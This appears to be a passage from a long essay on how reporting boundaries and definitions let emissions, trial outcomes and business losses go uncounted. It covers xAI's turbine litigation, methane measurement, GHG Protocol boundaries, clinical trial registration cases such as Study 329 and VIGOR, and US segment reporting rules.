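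The dispute has since moved a few miles south to Southaven, Mississippi, where turbines supply a second data centre, Colossus 2. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued under the Clean Air Act, the main US air pollution law, alleging that xAI unlawfully installed and ran dozens of turbines there, according to Law360's *XAI Fails To Dodge Miss. NAACP Pollution Suit*. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports that the turbines together allegedly emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde, a carcinogen, every year.

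On 30 October 2026 a federal court released a ruling by Judge Debra Brown refusing to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit over xAI's turbines. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that she found the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's plan for meeting federal air standards. Ireland's *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* (2026) reports that she also confirmed the NAACP's right to sue. The US Justice Department had also tried and failed to stop the suit, an outcome Earthjustice welcomed in *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026).

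The judge hasn't decided whether xAI broke the law, but she rejected the label that would have exempted the turbines from the permit rules. Nothing in her ruling shows that xAI meant to hide them, and dozens of gas turbines would have been difficult to hide from the people living nearby. The case shows how slowly a court can correct a boundary. More than two years passed between the first turbines in Memphis and a ruling on whether similar machines were mobile, during which the companies had the electricity they needed.

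### Counting neighbours as one source

US air rules have long addressed a related problem. A new plant generally needs the strictest kind of permit if it could emit more than 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant, or 100 tons in certain industries. If an operator installs six generators that could each emit 50 tons a year, together they could emit 300 tons, which is above the 250-ton threshold. But each generator would fall far below that threshold if it were counted as a separate source.

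The EPA's rules therefore combine equipment into a single source when it belongs to the same broad industrial group, stands on the same or adjacent land, and is under common control. An operator can't avoid the threshold by applying for six permits or putting each generator in the name of a different subsidiary, because the law defines what counts as a single source.

The rule depends on its definitions, and lawyers have fought over "adjacent" for decades. Summit Petroleum ran a gas-processing plant in Michigan and about 100 wells spread over 43 square miles. The EPA treated them as one source because the wells and the plant depended on each other. In 2012 a federal appeals court rejected this reasoning, holding that "adjacent" means physically close, regardless of how the operations are connected. The court's reading is easier for companies and inspectors to apply. It also lets an operator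 avoid having its equipment counted as one source by spacing it out, if the extra pipe isn't too expensive.

In 2018 the EPA narrowed its interpretation of "common control" to focus on whether one company can dictate decisions that affect another's compliance with air pollution rules. A firm that depends on its neighbour for all its business may therefore still count as separate. Regulators face much the same difficulty here as joint ventures pose under the Protocol, but they have the advantage that the operator can't choose the definition that suits it.

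### Measuring methane from the air

Methane is a powerful greenhouse gas that leaks from oil and gas equipment, and researchers can compare records based on company data with measurements that companies don't control. Companies have traditionally estimated much of their methane by counting equipment and multiplying by a standard factor. If a company has 1,000 valves and a typical valve leaks 10 kilograms a year, the company reports 10,000 kilograms. The method is cheap and consistent, but it counts a valve that has jammed open the same as one that works.

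In *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements*, Evan Sherwin and colleagues (2024) combined 15 aerial surveys that detected methane by how it absorbs sunlight or laser light. The surveys spanned six US regions and covered 52% of onshore oil production and 29% of gas production. The researchers estimated that 2.95% of the gas produced in these regions escaped, about three times the rate in the government's national inventory. Regional estimates ranged from 0.75% to 9.63%. In most surveys, fewer than 2% of well sites caused at least half of well-site emissions.

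That last finding helps explain the gap, because a standard factor captures a few enormous leaks poorly. Satellite images show the same problem elsewhere. In *Global assessment of oil and gas methane ultra-emitters*, Thomas Lauvaux and colleagues (2022) searched two years of these images for very large releases. They estimated that the releases added up to 8% to 12% of methane emissions from oil and gas production worldwide, and that existing inventories didn't account for them.

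A company could apply the government-approved factors honestly and still report far too little, so the comparison doesn't show that companies cheated. Aerial surveys can also be inaccurate, because they capture brief moments, miss small leaks that researchers must estimate by simulation, and depend on estimates of wind speed. The six regions also weren't a random sample of the country. Even so, these errors would have to be very large, and mostly in one direction, to explain a threefold difference.

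An independent measurement can show that emissions are missing, but not which company should count them. If a plume appears over a site with three operators and a shared pipeline, the Protocol's three approaches might each assign it differently. Independent records can also stop. An affiliate of the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, built the MethaneSAT satellite to measure emissions across whole oil and gas regions. It lost contact with the ground in June 2025, after little more than a year in orbit.

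In 2024 the EPA adopted a programme under which approved outsiders could notify it of leaks above 100 kilograms an hour, and the operator would then have to investigate. The agency later postponed the programme, but the design is still useful because the company would have to investigate even if the outsider hadn't proved who was responsible.

### Should companies keep a choice?

GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025) sets out a draft that would narrow companies' choice of boundary without removing it. The draft would abolish equity share, which only 2% of the companies reporting publicly to CDP used in 2023. Companies should normally use financial control, with the same boundary as their financial accounts. Where this gives an incomplete picture, they should separately report emissions over which they have only operational control. They could still choose operational control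 alone, but would have to explain why. The draft would also make scope 3 reporting compulsory, subject to an exclusion threshold, so companies could no longer keep emissions out of their reports simply by moving them to scope 3.

One practical reason for keeping operational control is that a single compulsory approach could force some companies to prepare two sets of figures. When the draft appeared, European reporting rules required financial control, while international rules let companies choose. The right boundary also depends on what people want to know. An investor may want emissions that match the company's accounts, to compare tonnes with revenue. A manager trying to cut emissions may care more about the plants whose equipment she can replace. In the three-plant example, the firm can change how plant B runs from day to day, but a report based only on financial control would leave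 that plant out.

The argument against letting companies choose freely is that they can switch when it suits them. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that in July one member of the working group revising the standard worried that a company could lower its reported scope 1 and 2 emissions by leasing assets instead of owning them, even though the emissions stayed the same. Others noted that accounting rules keep some short-term leases off the balance sheet. If the reporting boundary followed the balance sheet, a data centre operator that leased its turbines for eleven months could leave their emissions out of scope 1, much as a 364-day exemption could let it run them without a permit.

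The group couldn't agree on a solution. Of 42 members polled, 13 preferred to follow the balance sheet, nine preferred to count any asset a company has the right to use, 12 wanted the treatment to depend on the company's chosen approach, and eight abstained. Members come from companies such as Duke Energy and Procter & Gamble, and from environmental organisations, universities and accounting firms. This mix makes it harder for one interest to write the rules, but slows agreement. The Protocol's other rules have also caused arguments. According to Accounting Today's *Dispute over counting forest carbon roils global standard-setter* (2026), a scientist resigned from WRI amid disagreement over how companies should count forest carbon.

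Companies will be able to keep choosing among the options in the current rules for some time. In July 2026, GHG Protocol (2026) announced that it would merge its corporate rules with those of the International Organization for Standardization. It moved the public consultation from mid-2026 to the second quarter of 2027, and publication from the end of 2027 to the last quarter of 2028. It is also considering separate statements for physical emissions, emissions adjusted for certificates and contracts, and the effects of a company's climate projects. If it adopts them, the company in the certificate example would have to report both its 4,000 tonnes and its 1,000, and couldn't subtract one kind of claim from another.

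Separate statements are a good way to keep a choice without misleading people, and they could also work for organisational boundaries. Under the draft, a company that rejects the recommended approach would have to disclose its reasons, and the draft recommends that these include the result of comparing the operations and assets under each kind of control. But the draft doesn't require the company to give the emissions of the operations it leaves out. A reader of the three-plant firm's report might learn that plant C was outside the boundary without learning that it emitted 800 tonnes.

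## What did clinical trial registration fail to count?

Neighbours can see a power station, but people outside a clinical trial may not know it exists. Before registries existed, a drug company could run ten trials of a pill and publish only the three that went well, and a doctor reading the journals couldn't know about the other seven. Researchers could be just as selective within one trial by measuring a dozen signs of recovery and presenting the one that improved as the outcome they had set out to test. AI developers can similarly publish only their best benchmark scores.

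Registration is meant to prevent both. Before the first patient joins, the researchers enter the trial in a public registry, stating its design, who may take part and its *primary outcome*, the main measurement they will use to judge the treatment. They don't know the results yet, so they can't choose the entries to suit them. Later, an outsider can go through the registry and look for each trial's results, as an auditor does when testing completeness.

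ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry, opened in 2000 under a 1997 law that covered trials for serious or life-threatening diseases. In *Beyond Trial Registration*, Sim and Detmer (2005) noted that compliance was incomplete even where the law required registration. They wanted a complete public register partly because of a scandal in 2004, when GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) settled a $2.5 million lawsuit over the suppression of results showing that its antidepressant Paxil increased suicidal thoughts in children.

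### Two ways to make people register

Medical journals applied the first effective pressure to register trials. In September 2004 a committee of leading editors announced that their journals would refuse to publish unregistered trials. From 1 July 2005, researchers had to register a new trial before enrolling anyone, and they had until mid-September to register trials already under way. The editors had no legal powers, but scientists need publications for their careers and companies need them to persuade doctors. The same approach, making a benefit depend on a record, could also be applied to AI agents.

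Deborah Zarin and colleagues, who ran ClinicalTrials.gov, reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the number of registered trials rose 73% between May and October 2005, from 13,153 to 22,714. But companies left the primary outcome field blank in about a quarter of the entries they added during those months. These trials were registered, but their researchers could still choose the primary outcome later.

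Not every journal follows the editors' rule, so trials can also be published without advance registration. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had registered 698 of them in advance and published 750 as journal articles, so at least 52 were published without advance registration.

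The second pressure was a 2007 US law that requires sponsors (the companies, universities or others responsible for a trial) to publish results as well as register. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors*, a law firm's summary, says results are generally due on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the trial's primary completion date, roughly when researchers take the last measurement of the primary outcome. The duty covers only an "applicable clinical trial", which broadly means a controlled trial of a drug or device that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. OncoDaily's *FDA Calls for Transparency* notes that the duty does not cover phase 1 trials (early tests, usually of safety and dosage) or feasibility trials of devices.

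That boundary leaves out much research. In October 2020, thirty British universities had 1,468 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov that had finished more than 13 months earlier but had no results posted there. According to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*, the US law applied to only four of those trials. The true number was probably higher, because the count ignored a February 2020 court ruling that extended the duty to report results to trials from 2007 to 2017. Even so, a university could fail to report results for hundreds of trials while breaking the law in very few cases.

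Many sponsors didn't comply even when the law clearly applied. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre found in *The Lancet* in 2020 that, of 4,209 trials due to report results, 41% had done so within the year and 64% at all. In 2026, an FDA review found no public results for nearly 30% of the trials "highly likely" to be covered, according to Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026). This suggests only modest progress, though the two figures come from different sets of trials, so the improvement may be smaller or larger than it looks.

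On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. As Wicks and Clissold (2026) point out in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, the agency was still seeking "voluntary compliance" with an existing duty. It can fine an offender up to $10,000 a day, but RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* found that it had imposed no such fines in the previous five years. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reports that in October it sent formal noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex. The FDA doesn't publicly track who complies, so Oxford's Bennett Institute does.

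The editors had an easier job than the lawmakers, so it would be misleading to say that they succeeded where the law failed. Filling in a form before a trial takes little effort and reveals nothing embarrassing, but by the time a sponsor has to publish results, it knows whether it likes them. Journals may also have no hold over the sponsor by then, since a company that doesn't want to publish a disappointing trial loses nothing if a journal refuses it.

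### Patients who leave before the count starts

The results of a trial usually cover the patients whom researchers *randomised*, or assigned to a treatment by chance. Some trials first have a *run-in period*, in which every candidate takes one or more of the study drugs for a few weeks, and researchers randomise only those who tolerate them. This is pre-filtering, although researchers normally do it openly.

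PARADIGM-HF, a large trial in people with heart failure, compared a new drug, sacubitril/valsartan, with an older one, enalapril. *“Real World” Eligibility for Sacubitril/Valsartan in Unselected Heart Failure Patients* describes the steps patients went through before randomisation. They had to have been taking enalapril or a similar drug for at least four weeks. They then took enalapril for three to five weeks, building up to the full dose. Those who tolerated it took a lower dose of the new drug for one or two weeks, then the full dose for another two to four. At each step they needed satisfactory kidney function and potassium levels, and before randomisation their blood pressure couldn't be too low.

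About a fifth of the patients dropped out before randomisation. *Neprilysin Inhibitors in Heart Failure* puts the losses, from intolerance or other causes, at 10.4% during the enalapril stage and 10.3% during the sacubitril/valsartan stage. Patients with lower blood pressure, weaker kidneys or more severe heart failure were more likely to leave. The researchers randomised and analysed the remaining 8,399 and followed them for a median of 27 months. *Efficacy of Angiotensin Converting Enzyme Inhibitors and Angiotensin Receptor-Neprilysin Inhibitors* reports that 13.3% of those on sacubitril/valsartan died of cardiovascular causes, against 16.5% of those on enalapril.

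That comparison is still valid, because the patients who remained after the run-in were randomly assigned to the two drugs. But the run-in makes both drugs look easier to tolerate than they are. Among randomised patients, 14.0% of those on the new drug had symptoms of low blood pressure, compared with 9.2% on enalapril, but all of them had already tolerated both drugs during the run-in. Suppose 1,000 people start a drug, 100 stop during the run-in because their blood pressure drops too far, and 14% of the other 900 have symptoms later. The trial's reported rate would be 14%, but a doctor who gives the drug to 1,000 similar people should expect about 226 cases, or nearly 23%. The gap in PARADIGM-HF was probably smaller, since some patients left for unrelated reasons.

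A run-in spares people who react badly from months on an unsuitable drug. It also makes the trial more informative, because researchers normally count patients in their randomly assigned group even if they stop taking the drug, so many early dropouts would blur any difference between the groups. Some later evidence is also reassuring. Patients whose blood pressure fell during the run-in, but who recovered enough to continue, benefited about as much as the others, though nobody knows whether those who left would have. PARADIGM-HF's researchers published how many people they lost at each stage, so a doctor can allow for the filter. The invented lab started its log after the filter and published no tally of rewrites, so its readers could not do the same.

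### Outcomes that change after registration

Anyone can compare the primary outcome that researchers announced with the one they published. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues at Oxford (2019) systematically checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They used each trial's protocol, its detailed plan, if they could find one dating from before the trial began, and otherwise its registry entry. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the researchers disclosed the change in the article.

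The articles correctly reported only 76% of the planned primary outcomes as primary and 55% of the planned secondary outcomes as secondary. They also included an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without declaring them as new. Demoting a primary outcome to a secondary one is reclassification, while omitting it is closer to pre-filtering.

Researchers who can choose among many outcomes have a good chance of finding one that looks statistically significant, even if the drug does nothing. The trials had planned about 12 secondary outcomes each. If researchers test a useless drug on 12 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, there is a 46% chance that at least one will. Real outcomes tend to rise and fall together, which lowers that figure, but it remains far above 5%.

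The team wrote to the journals about each of the 58 trials with undeclared discrepancies. The journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received, although both belonged to the group of journals that had forced researchers to register trials in 2005. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* accepted all of theirs, at least online. *The Lancet* printed most of its letters, after an average delay of 150 days.

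Some of the editors' replies were weak. The *New England Journal* said it lacked the space to report every planned outcome, but its articles added an average of about three new outcomes each without declaring them. It also said that any interested reader could compare the article with the registry and the protocol, which took the Oxford team between one and seven hours per trial. *JAMA* considered inaccurate registry entries more a matter for the people who oversee registries.

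The editors at *Annals* had a better argument. They wrote that specifying outcomes in advance is important but "not an altar at which to worship", because early plans can turn out to be wrong. Researchers may discover halfway through that a test is unreliable, or another trial may reveal a side effect they ought to start measuring. But the Oxford team objected only to making such changes without telling the reader.

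COMPare doesn't show why the researchers changed their outcomes, and the team deliberately avoided commenting on motives. It also didn't measure whether the changes made treatments look better, though an earlier review that Goldacre and colleagues cite found that switching favoured statistically significant results in about half the trials that had been checked for this. The figures for individual journals are rough, since the *BMJ* contributed only three trials. The overall finding is more reliable, because the team put all its coding online for the researchers and editors to challenge and knows of two errors among 756 discrepancies.

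### Suicidal behaviour under a milder name

A registry entry has to name a trial's outcomes, but it doesn't have to settle what researchers will call each side effect. Study 329 shows how much this can matter. SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GSK, ran the trial between 1994 and 1998, before the registry opened. In the trial, 275 adolescents with major depression received paroxetine (Paxil), the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo. A 2001 article presented paroxetine as effective and safe for this age group. In 2015, after GSK had given them access to the original data, Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues concluded in *Restoring Study 329* that paroxetine was neither effective nor safe for these patients.

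When a patient in a trial has a bad experience, the doctor describes it in ordinary words, and someone translates it into a standard term from a coding dictionary. Study 329's protocol didn't say which dictionary to use. The company used its own, where the usual term for suicidal thoughts and acts was "emotional lability", which could also describe a teenager who cries easily. Le Noury and colleagues recoded the doctors' words with the dictionary that is now standard, without knowing which drug each patient had taken.

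| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article of 2001 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's full study report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Reanalysis of 2015 | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The count rose from five to eleven partly because of recoding and partly because the reanalysis included the weeks in which patients were coming off the drugs. Le Noury and colleagues accept that other reasonable decisions about a few patients would give different totals. One case in the imipramine group and one in the placebo group were only possible cases.

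The 2001 article also put psychiatric events in the same "nervous system" category as headaches and dizziness, which are common whatever people take. That category had 115 events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo, a ratio of less than two to one. Without the headaches and dizziness, there were 61 events on paroxetine and 15 on placebo, or about four to one. The article also left out types of event that affected fewer than 5% of patients. The 2007 law has a similar threshold for side effects that aren't serious, but sponsors have to report all the serious ones.

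Some events were simply left off the company's list. Le Noury and colleagues read the original case files of 93 patients and found 23 such events in patients taking paroxetine. An auditor could have caught these by checking that each event in the files appeared on the list. The problem with "emotional lability" would have been harder to catch, because those entries were all on the list and correctly labelled under the company's dictionary.

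Registration would probably have helped readers check the claim that the drug worked. On the main planned measure, a depression score, patients improved by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. The protocol had set 4 points as the smallest difference that mattered. The only significant benefits in the article came from four measures that weren't in the protocol. According to the company's report, these measures were in an analysis plan written before anyone knew which patients had received which treatment. The reanalysis team repeatedly asked GSK for evidence of that and never got it.

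GSK maintained that the article reflected its authors' "honestly-held views" and wasn't misleading. In 2012 the company agreed to pay $3 billion to settle a much wider set of civil and criminal charges, including unlawful promotion of Paxil for adolescents and the allegation that GSK had helped to prepare and distribute a misleading article (Retraction Watch, *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher*, 2025). Two members of the reanalysis team had worked as experts for people suing GSK, so it matters that they coded blind and published their data. None of this establishes that anybody chose the words "emotional lability" to hide suicidal behaviour, and the company was already using that dictionary at the time.

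The journal that published the 2001 article attached a formal warning to it in September 2025 while carrying out a review. A judge has since dismissed a lawsuit seeking to force a retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*.

### Heart attacks after the cut-off date

Researchers have to stop counting at some point, and the date they choose can also leave events out of the report. The VIGOR trial compared Merck's painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) with an older one, naproxen, in more than 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. It mainly tested whether rofecoxib was gentler on the stomach and gut, but the researchers also monitored heart problems.

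The article appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000 and counted 17 heart attacks among patients on rofecoxib and four among those on naproxen. Three more patients on rofecoxib had had heart attacks after the cut-off date. In *Expression of Concern* (2005), Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, then editors of the journal, recalculated the results with all 20 rofecoxib cases. The estimated risk on rofecoxib rose from 4.25 to 5 times the risk on naproxen.

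That change is modest, and the ratio rose mostly because the naproxen group had no heart attacks in the extra weeks. Patients on rofecoxib had about 7 per 1,000 person-years both before the cut-off and overall, so the three cases don't mean that the drug became more dangerous near the end. The omission mattered more for the article's reassuring conclusion that the risk differed between patients who already needed aspirin for their hearts and everyone else. All three missing patients were in the second group, by far the larger one. With them included, that group had 12 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen, instead of 9 and 4. The editors called the article's conclusion misleading.

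Merck defended leaving out the three heart attacks by saying they came after a "pre-specified cut-off date", the Canadian medical journal CMAJ reported. According to the trade magazine MM+M, Merck also said that it had disclosed them to the FDA in 2000 and that they didn't materially change the article's conclusions. Fixing a date in advance is normally good practice, but the editors of the journal that published the trial reported in 2006 that Merck had chosen this date shortly before the trial ended, and that it was a month earlier than the cut-off for stomach and gut problems. For that month, the trial counted stomach and gut problems, on which rofecoxib was expected to do well, but not heart attacks.

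A memo that emerged in a lawsuit showed that at least two of the authors knew about the three heart attacks more than four months before publication. The editors also found that somebody had deleted other data on heart problems from the manuscript two days before submission. The deletion was obviously deliberate, but the editors didn't establish the reason.

The missing heart attacks became public in February 2001 through a second record, the FDA's files. The journal's editors saw the new figures that year but assumed the authors had learned of the cases too late to include them. James Wright, who was advising law firms in the litigation, told *CMAJ* that the editors should have reacted then. Merck withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004, after finding that it doubled the risk of heart attack and stroke.

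*Reporting bias in medical research* describes a similar case with a related painkiller, celecoxib. An article reported fewer ulcers after six months of treatment. Its authors already had the data for the full twelve months, which showed no advantage, but left those data out.

### When a brain scan became a clinical trial

A definition can also be too broad. In 2014 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, defined a clinical trial as any study that assigns people to an intervention to evaluate its effect on a health-related biomedical or behavioural outcome. When the NIH began to explain in 2017 how it would apply this definition, many psychologists and neuroscientists discovered that they might be running clinical trials. A researcher who showed volunteers two kinds of picture and scanned their brains was arguably assigning an intervention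 and measuring its effect.

Thousands of researchers signed an open letter asking the NIH to reconsider. They argued that their experiments tested how the mind works, not whether a treatment helps anyone, and that the forms, training and reporting would slow research without protecting patients. They also worried that filling ClinicalTrials.gov with their studies would confuse people looking for treatments. After Congress told it to hold off in 2018, the NIH delayed enforcing the registration and reporting rules for basic research.

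A narrower boundary would have saved the researchers work, but they argued for it in public, and much of their case was sound. The NIH reasonably argued that basic researchers can also leave disappointing experiments unpublished, and that taxpayers had paid for those experiments. A separate register with fewer fields would have met most of both sides' concerns.

### Did registration change the results?

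The best-known evidence that registration worked is Kaplan and Irvin's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (2015). It covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, and none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication.

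This perfect split is the main weakness of the comparison, because anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the fall. Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. The later trials didn't test treatments against noticeably tougher alternatives, since about 60% used a placebo in both periods. Companies were getting fewer drugs to market, but nearly all of these trials tested treatments that had already been studied. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, making it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and Kaplan and Irvin couldn't rule this out. The NHLBI had also become much more involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin explicitly decline to say that registration caused the change.

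In 18 of the 25 later trials listed, funding began before 2000, and so before ClinicalTrials.gov existed. Registration can't have fixed the outcome measures of those trials before they started, though it may have done so before anyone saw the results. The gap in results between earlier and later trials doesn't seem to be explained by the earlier ones' greater use of indirect measures, such as blood pressure or artery width, which are often easier to improve than survival. Among trials whose primary outcome was an event such as a death, stroke or heart attack, seven of the 14 earlier ones found a benefit, compared with one of the 21 later ones.

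The later trials themselves provide more persuasive evidence. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If their researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, about half of the trials could have reported a success, close to the 57% that did so in the earlier period. This doesn't prove that the earlier researchers chose their outcomes that way, but it shows that doing so could have produced a similar success rate.

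Kaplan and Irvin picked large NHLBI trials because researchers publish nearly all of them, so missing trials couldn't distort the comparison much. Because of that choice, their study can't show whether registration revealed hidden trials. It also provides little evidence about trials that companies run on their own products, where the temptation to choose a flattering outcome is presumably stronger.

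## What happened when managers defined their own business segments?

In the article on Study 329, suicidal behaviour was harder to notice because it shared a category with headaches and dizziness. A company's accounts can hide a loss in much the same way. If a company makes televisions and films, investors can't tell from its total profit whether the televisions are covering losses on the films. Stock market rules require public companies to publish separate results for their main parts, called *segments*. *The Impact of SFAS No. 131 on Information and Monitoring* (Berger and Hann, 2003) cites a survey of 140 leading analysts, most of whom rated segment figures as the most useful data for their investment decisions.

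A business segment is a unit of account. Since the late 1990s, American rules have based the boundaries between segments on how each company's managers run the business.

### From industries to operating segments

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting standards, issued its first segment standard, SFAS 14, in 1976. It required companies to report by "industry segment". *Segment Reporting*, a release from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American public companies, defines an industry segment as a part of a company that sold a product or service, or a group of related ones, mainly to outside customers for a profit.

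SFAS 14 didn't specify how broad an industry could be, so a diversified company could report all its business as one industry. IBM said it was in the information systems business and gave no breakdown. "We thought they could be more informative than that," Timothy Lucas of the FASB told the Los Angeles Times (1997).

In June 1997 the FASB replaced SFAS 14 with SFAS 131, which takes the *management approach*, meaning that a company reports the segments its own management uses. According to *Segment reporting* (2026), a guide from the accounting firm EY, a part of the company is an "operating segment" if it meets three conditions. It does business that may bring in revenue and incur expenses, separate financial information about it is available, and the "chief operating decision maker" regularly reviews its results to judge its performance and decide what resources to give it. That decision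 maker is often the chief executive but can be a committee. SEC staff generally regard a quarterly review as regular.

The FASB moved SFAS 131 into its codified rules as ASC 280 in 2009. The IASB adopted SFAS 131's approach in its international standard, IFRS 8, which replaced a standard that divided companies by related products and by geography, according to Better Regulation's copy of the Board's reasons.

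A company doesn't have to publish every operating segment. It may merge two of them if they have similar economic characteristics, such as similar long-term gross margins (the share of sales left after the direct cost of the goods). They must also be similar in their products, production processes, customers, methods of distribution and, where relevant, regulation. After any mergers, the company must report each segment that reaches 10% on at least one of these tests:

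- its revenue, including sales to other segments, against the revenue of all segments
- its profit or loss, against the combined profits of the profitable segments or the combined losses of the others, whichever is larger
- its assets, against the assets of all segments

If the reported segments bring in less than 75% of the company's revenue from outside customers, the company must report more segments until they reach 75%. It groups the rest in a category called "all other". It must also reconcile the segment totals to the totals in its main accounts and explain any difference.

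Whether two segments are "similar" depends partly on what else the company does. In EY's example, a conglomerate with consumer goods, financial services and construction businesses might treat all its consumer products as similar, but a company that sells only consumer products might not. The same two product lines could appear as one segment in the conglomerate's report and as two in the other company's.

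### How a merger hides a loss

Suppose a firm makes printers, ink and scanners, and loses money on the scanners. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

| | Revenue | Profit, three segments | Profit, two segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printers | 600 | 70 | 70 |
| Ink | 250 | 50 | 10 (ink and scanners together) |
| Scanners | 150 | −40 | |
| All segments | 1,000 | 80 | 80 |
| Head office costs | | −20 | −20 |
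| Whole company | 1,000 | 60 | 60 |

Both versions reconcile to a company profit of 60. If the firm had left out the scanners, its segment profits would have come to 120 and the auditor would have asked about the missing 40. Merging scanners with ink leaves no gap for the auditor to ask about. The investor sees a dull business earning 10 on sales of 400, and has no reason to ask whether the firm should stop making scanners.

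ASC 280 should prevent this if the chief executive reviews the three businesses separately. Scanners make up 15% of revenue, and their loss of 40 is far above the threshold of 12, which is 10% of the combined profits of printers and ink. The firm also couldn't plausibly merge scanners with ink, since ink earns a profit of 20% of sales and scanners lose 27%. But these tests apply only to operating segments. If the chief executive's quarterly report has a single line for ink and scanners, and she manages them as one business, they are one operating segment from the start and the firm never has to show that they are similar.

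### Why the board trusted managers' figures

The FASB's reasons for accepting internal figures, reprinted in the IASB's *Basis for Conclusions in SFAS 131* (2006), are still the best case for the management approach. Companies already have the figures, so publishing them costs little. Managers use them to make decisions, so they have a reason to want them right. Under SFAS 14, companies had prepared segment figures solely for outsiders, often by dividing shared costs arbitrarily. An auditor can also check whether the published segments match the internal ones by reading management reports or board minutes.

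Investors' analysts had asked for this approach, and accepted that two companies in the same industry might report differently because they were organised differently. Most of the managers who commented on the FASB's draft opposed it. Ettredge, Kwon and colleagues (2006) recount in *The Effect of SFAS No. 131 on the Cross-Segment Variability of Profits* that these managers feared competitors would exploit the details. Matrix Service Company wrote that publishing its gross margins at that level would virtually reveal its whole pricing structure. The FASB softened some requirements in response, but refused to exempt companies that claimed competitive harm, because it thought they might overuse the exemption.

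The board also let companies choose how to measure a segment's profit, which was more controversial. SFAS 131 doesn't define segment profit or require the figure to follow the accounting principles used in the company's main accounts. The board argued that some of those principles can't sensibly apply to a segment, and that any rule for sharing out costs would still leave a lot of discretion. It used pensions as an example. Suppose a company spends $1 million on pensions for two segments, one with 80 employees who earn $50,000 each and the other with 20 who earn $200,000 each. The company could reasonably divide the cost by number of employees, which would charge the first segment $800,000, or by total salary, which would charge it $500,000.

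James Leisenring, one of the board's seven members, voted against the standard. According to Hollie and Yu's *Do Reconciliations Of Segment Earnings Affect Stock Prices?* (2012), he supported using management's structure to identify the segments but objected to giving companies so much freedom in measuring segment earnings, because this would make companies harder to compare. He also worried that a company could charge a segment for the wear on a machine without counting the machine among that segment's assets, as Berger and Hann note, which would distort any comparison of the segment's profit with the assets it used.

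I find Leisenring's distinction persuasive.

Managers know best how they have divided up their business, but this doesn't mean they should also define profit. The FASB has since moved slightly toward this view. Under its *ASU 2023-07* (2023), at least one of the profit measures a company reports for its segments should be the one closest to the principles used in its main accounts.

The 2023 amendment also requires companies to disclose significant segment expenses, but only those that the chief operating decision maker regularly receives. Cheng and Wang's *Hidden Figures* cites a dissent from Christine Botosan, then a board member, who noted that some firms might tailor the reports they give that person to get the published result they prefer.

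### What the 1997 change revealed

When companies switched to SFAS 131, they had to restate the previous year's segments under the new standard. This let Berger and Hann compare two reports on the same company for the same year, one under each standard. The business was identical in both, so any difference came from the reporting rules.

Of the 2,999 companies in the sample, 22% had reported more than one segment under SFAS 14, and 40% did so under SFAS 131. IBM went from one segment to seven. 23% of companies reported more segments than before, and less than 2% reported fewer. Analysts had already worked out some of the new information, but their earnings forecasts became more accurate after companies that had changed their number of segments published it.

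Investors also changed their view of companies that had looked like single businesses. Diversified companies tend to trade at a lower value than comparable specialised ones, possibly because managers move money from good divisions to bad ones. Companies that had hidden their diversification had only a small discount before the change. Afterwards, their discount was slightly larger than the average for companies that had always reported several segments. This suggests that investors had missed something important because of the broad industry labels, though it doesn't show why any company chose its label.

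The number of segments is an imperfect measure of how much a company reveals. Ettredge and colleagues studied companies that reported several segments both before and after the new standard. Most reported the same number or fewer afterward, but the reported gap between their most and least profitable segments widened, so readers could see more of the differences within each company. Companies with more to lose from competition reported smaller gaps, and the new standard did little to change that.

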